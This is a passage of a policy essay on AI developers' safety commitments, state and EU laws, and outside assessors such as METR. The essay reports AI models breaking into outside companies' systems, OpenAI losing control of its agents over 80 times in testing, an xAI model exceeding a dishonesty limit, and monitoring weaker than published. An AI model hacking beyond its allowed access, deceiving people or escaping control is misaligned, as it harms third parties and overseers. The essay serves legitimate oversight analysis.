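In November 2026 Anthropic was tested on whether it would admit to reaching one of its own thresholds. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, was part of its preparations for selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company wrote there that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR then published its estimate of the speed-up, and on 10 November a second amendment stated that Anthropic had met the threshold.

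Anthropic relied on expected progress, as its policy allows. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that automation plausibly helped cause. On this point Anthropic followed the policy's wording, even though it could have waited for firmer evidence. But the February rewrite had also made such a finding much less burdensome for the company.

The finding has limited consequences under version 3.4 of the policy. The promises to delay still depend on competitors, and outside review is required only if Anthropic significantly redacts a Risk Report on a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must then send a nearly complete version to an outside reviewer within a week of giving the report to its board, and ask for public comments within 30 days. Heavy redaction seems likely, since Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration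 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

However, a model counts as highly capable under the policy only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. Zinner points out that Anthropic, in its 9 November report on Claude Mythos 5.2, said this model had not met it, though the company called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has met the threshold but has no model that requires outside review. Its last Risk Report appeared in August, so the next is due by February 2027 and should show which reading Anthropic adopts.

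Anthropic's plan for AI at this level also includes the comprehensive logs of its own AI development. In the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) set a target date of 1 January 2027 for these logs. It thought it plausible that its systems would dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and expected to have completed most of its goals by then. It declared the threshold met about seven weeks before the target date, so the danger arose slightly before the protection was planned to be in place. This breaks no promise, because the goal is non-binding and not yet due.

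### The tests side by side

The share of failures in this table can't be used to estimate how often AI developers break their promises, because journalists and watchdogs look for broken promises and a company that follows its rules seldom makes the news. A commitment's age is counted from when the developer adopted the wording that applied at the time.

| Promise | Age at the test | Precision | Who checked | Outcome |
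|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework by February 2025 | 9 months | Exact date, loose content | Anyone could | Nine of 16 kept it, xAI published a draft, six appear to have missed it |
| Google: safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 months | Moderate | Journalists | About three weeks late |
| OpenAI: safety report on GPT-4.1 | 21 months | Moderate | Journalists | None published, probably not required |
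| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for safety research | 10 months | Exact share, no yearly schedule | Former staff, through the press | Dropped, apparently well behind |
| Anthropic: testing rules in its first policy | Up to 13 months | Mostly high | Anthropic | Four admitted shortfalls |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 | 8 days for the security standard | Moderate | Anthropic | Kept, after a loosening |
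| xAI: dishonesty limit | About a week | High | Anyone could, from xAI's own figure | Missed |
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 months | Fairly high, but disputed | Midas Project and other critics | Probably missed |
| Google: new evaluations for Deep Think | About 5 months | Low | Midas Project | Unclear |
| OpenAI: safeguards for Astra at the Critical level | 16 months | Clear trigger, open-ended response | OpenAI | Apparently kept, at considerable cost |
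| Anthropic: eight Roadmap goals | Up to 8 months | Mostly high | Anthropic | Four kept, two kept or narrowly late, one revised, one partly missed |
| Anthropic: duties after meeting its AI research threshold | 4 months | Moderate | Anthropic, with METR assessing the pace of progress | Threshold declared, outside review not yet tested |

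## Do legal duties and outside assessors make AI safety policies more reliable?

Until January 2026, no American law specifically required an AI developer to follow its published safety policy. When xAI released a model in August 2025 that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, officials had no such law to enforce. California now requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, New York will do so from January 2027, and the European Union has comparable rules.

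### What the laws require

California's SB 53 applies in full to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the risks of using models inside the company. These developers must also report on their safety assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

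California's law lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, so their obligations depend largely on what they choose to promise. The law sets no capability thresholds and requires no particular safeguards. Developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors, but they don't have to use any.

The rule on changes is also lenient. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days afterwards to publish the new text and a justification. On a natural reading, a developer could loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model the next day that the old rule would have blocked, and publish the change and its justification on 31 March. Nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification. Anthropic's own policy is stricter because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

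SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to follow the current wording but hardly any reason to leave it unchanged. In the earlier example, a promise had a 62.5% chance of surviving until its test and an 80% chance of then passing, or 50% overall. If a legal penalty raised the chance of passing to 95%, the overall chance would rise to 59%. But if the penalty also made companies quicker to loosen their promises, so that only half survived, the overall chance would fall to about 48%, slightly below the 50% without the law.

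New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's SB 53. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail", a phrase that SB 53 lacks, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. But the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

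The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories send the Commission their safety framework and record what they later change and why. They must publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The Code goes further than either state law on outside checks because signatories must normally use independent evaluators, though they choose the evaluators themselves.

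| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Must publish a policy | Yes | Yes, in detail | A summary, where needed |
| Must follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Must justify changes | Publicly, within 30 days | Publicly, within 30 days | To the Commission |
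| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Gallagher objects that a fine of $1 million does little to deter companies of this size, and cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that revenue, a delay that lost the company 1% of one week's sales would cost it nearly four times the Californian maximum. The European maximum would be about $600 million, enough to affect a decision about a release. A court ruling that a developer had broken its own safety rules might also damage its reputation, whatever the fine, because a lawsuit attracts far more attention than a missed target in an annual report.

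### Enforcement so far

California's SB 53 did not cover its first big test, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Developers have to report an incident only if it causes death or injury, if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody can easily meet none of these conditions. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing his broader bill, SB 1047, two years earlier.

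In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless announced a formal investigation of the breach, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state had sued by 16 November, ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

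The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but gave the investigators little information that wasn't already public. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

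The case suggests that older, general laws may do more than SB 53 to enforce safety promises. The unfair competition law covers a company's misleading assurances wherever it made them, while SB 53 requires a company to comply only with its official framework. The state is also asking for an injunction, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company much more than $1 million.

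California does not appear to have penalized any developer under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its policy required, but the company told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The European Commission has been able to impose fines only since August.

SB 53 may be useful even if California rarely fines anyone. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policies, and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report recommends that California build its capacity to assess models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, but this recommendation would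 require more of developers.

The definition of a frontier model may also need to change. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

### Two safety documents for each company

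A developer subject to SB 53 must decide which document counts as its framework. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to serve as its framework under the law. OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. Both companies kept their better-known safety policies as voluntary documents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* overlaps a good deal with its voluntary Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, the upper two of the governance framework's three risk tiers closely resemble the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. The two frameworks differ more in what happens when a model reaches those levels.

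| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion |
| Manipulation of people | Removed in 2025 | Included, without thresholds so far |
| Safeguards | Set standards for High and Critical models | Whatever is "appropriate" to make the risk acceptable |
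| Halt to development | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No explicit halt |
| Release | Only with the required safeguards | Only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Competitor clause | Yes | No |
| Reasons for changes | No legal duty to publish them | Published within 30 days |

The legal document covers smaller disasters than the voluntary one, includes manipulation, and doesn't let OpenAI lower its safeguards because a rival has done so. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, so an attorney general would find it hard to prove that the company had released a model above that level. The most specific promises, including the pause clause, appear only in the voluntary document. The Frontier Governance Framework also has no equivalent of the rule on misalignment safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, so a watchdog making the same complaint today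 would have a weaker legal case.

According to Gallagher, Anthropic's legal document contains even less, defining tiers of risk but attaching no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's voluntary policy, by contrast, requires the company to maintain its ASL-3 protections, publish Risk Reports every three to six months, and delay its models in certain competitive situations. If Anthropic failed to publish a Risk Report on time, it would break its own policy without necessarily breaking the law.

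Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, sees this as a way to avoid accountability, because Anthropic's detailed promises aren't legally binding and its legally binding ones are "vague and discretionary". She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its legal framework, because the framework is so easy to follow.

Anthropic and OpenAI say their voluntary policies and legal documents serve different purposes. Anthropic wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the measures it considers most important, rather than expand it to address every legal obligation. It also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something much worse than the law does, such as a threat to human existence. OpenAI says its legal document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulations, and that its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

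These are decent reasons for having two documents, but they don't explain why the legal one should contain weaker promises. Either company could have copied its main safeguards into the legal document. The more likely explanation is that SB 53 punishes a company for breaking a precise promise but not for failing to make one, so any competent lawyer would advise vague wording. New York's requirement of a detailed description might help, depending on how strictly the new office interprets it.

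SB 53 can still apply to voluntary policies, however, because it also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule covers statements outside the official framework too. A developer that publicly claimed to be following its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it could therefore face a penalty, although one that openly announced it was abandoning the policy probably could not.

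OpenAI may also have made stronger promises that the public can't see. Its legal document serves in Europe as a public summary of a fuller framework, so the European Commission may be able to hold the company to more than an outside reader can.

Legal minimum standards would address the problem more directly, but legislators might choose the wrong ones. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because the technology is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards. She agrees that officials shouldn't write the technical details, and points to financial accounting, where an expert private body writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Companies can't choose their own rules, and the rules can change without a new law.

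### Who checks the developers

Outsiders would not see most breaches of either kind of document. Employees can see more, and SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. SB 53 may not protect an employee who reports only that the company has ignored its voluntary policy.

Developers have also recently given access to more outside assessors. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

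Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The staff resemble those examiners more in access than in authority, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank examiner works for the government and the bank can't end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded" assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that examines the inner workings of models. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

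Anthropic's voluntary policy separately requires outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Anthropic selects the reviewers with the Trust's approval. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

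Anthropic may withhold from the reviewers only what it must for legal reasons. They can publish criticism and say whether the company's redactions were reasonable, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. However, Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, so each might see only part of it. A reviewer who reads only the security section might not notice that the misalignment section casts doubt on one of its assumptions.

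The policy has no specific rule on who pays outside assessors. It excludes teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income, but it doesn't rule out a fee. In the past, METR has taken no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Taking no payment removes the most obvious reason to please developers, but METR still needs their cooperation to do its work.

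### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's first major review under closer access appeared on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

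The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. An argument based on what models can't do gets weaker as models improve, while one based on good safeguards might hold for longer. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. A favourable result from a test that might miss the problem is weak evidence, like a year without a breach in which nothing tested the commitment.

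The review also showed the value of giving outside assessors access to unpublished material. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would have had no way to know that they were too optimistic about the monitoring.

In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. It also concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration, which mattered because the pace of progress determines whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

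Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR's estimate. The company had already warned that it might soon meet the threshold, so the estimate may not have changed the outcome, but it would have made a denial much harder to defend. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment, arguing that the evidence could help others accelerate their own research. That is a plausible safety reason, but it means outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement because they can't check the evidence themselves.

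### How this compares with other industries

These arrangements have some of the features that made checks effective elsewhere. The assessors at Anthropic have unusually good access and have already published findings that the company had reason to dislike. Before the reforms, auditors in Gujarat almost never reported such findings. METR also assessed the risk itself, whereas Responsible Care's auditors checked only whether a company had a management system. Anthropic's yearly compliance review covers only procedures, so it is closer to Responsible Care's audits.

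The weakest point is that each developer chooses its own assessors, and a developer that expects bad findings can invite nobody. Anthropic's willingness to admit METR is therefore some evidence in its favour, but it is little guide to what would happen if every developer had to accept an assessor of its own choosing. Long stays inside a company might also make assessors more sympathetic to it, as the research on repeat visits to factories suggests. Rotating the six METR staff members would be an easy way to reduce this danger.

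No arrangement yet includes systematic repeat measurements like the ones that exposed false readings in Gujarat. OpenAI could introduce them by having two of its four assessors test the same safeguard without seeing each other's results. If they disagreed, readers would learn that at least one of the methods was unreliable. METR works with both companies, which makes its findings easier to compare, but a problem its methods miss could go undetected at both.

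A negative finding has no automatic consequences either. Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to stop or change anything when a reviewer disagrees with a Risk Report, and SB 53 doesn't penalize a company because an assessor criticizes it. An assessor's report could help an attorney general build a case, but only about a promise the law covers.

New York comes closest to solving the problem of assessors being paid by the companies they assess. Large developers will share the running costs of the state's new office, much as a central fund paid the auditors in Gujarat, so no single company can stop paying because it dislikes the office's conclusions. But the office will mainly receive documents from developers, and the law doesn't explicitly allow it to station inspectors inside those companies.

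A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create licensed organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill, arguing that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies only when it reviewed its records months later.

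Freedman and Hadfield expect the bill to create a market for verification, which would draw expertise out of the AI companies. But if developers could pick the most lenient verifier, verifiers would again have a reason to be lenient. Auditors in Gujarat could lose their certificates for false reports, and many reported false readings anyway. A licence would work better if the government assigned the verifiers, paid them from a common fund and had someone else repeat some of their tests.
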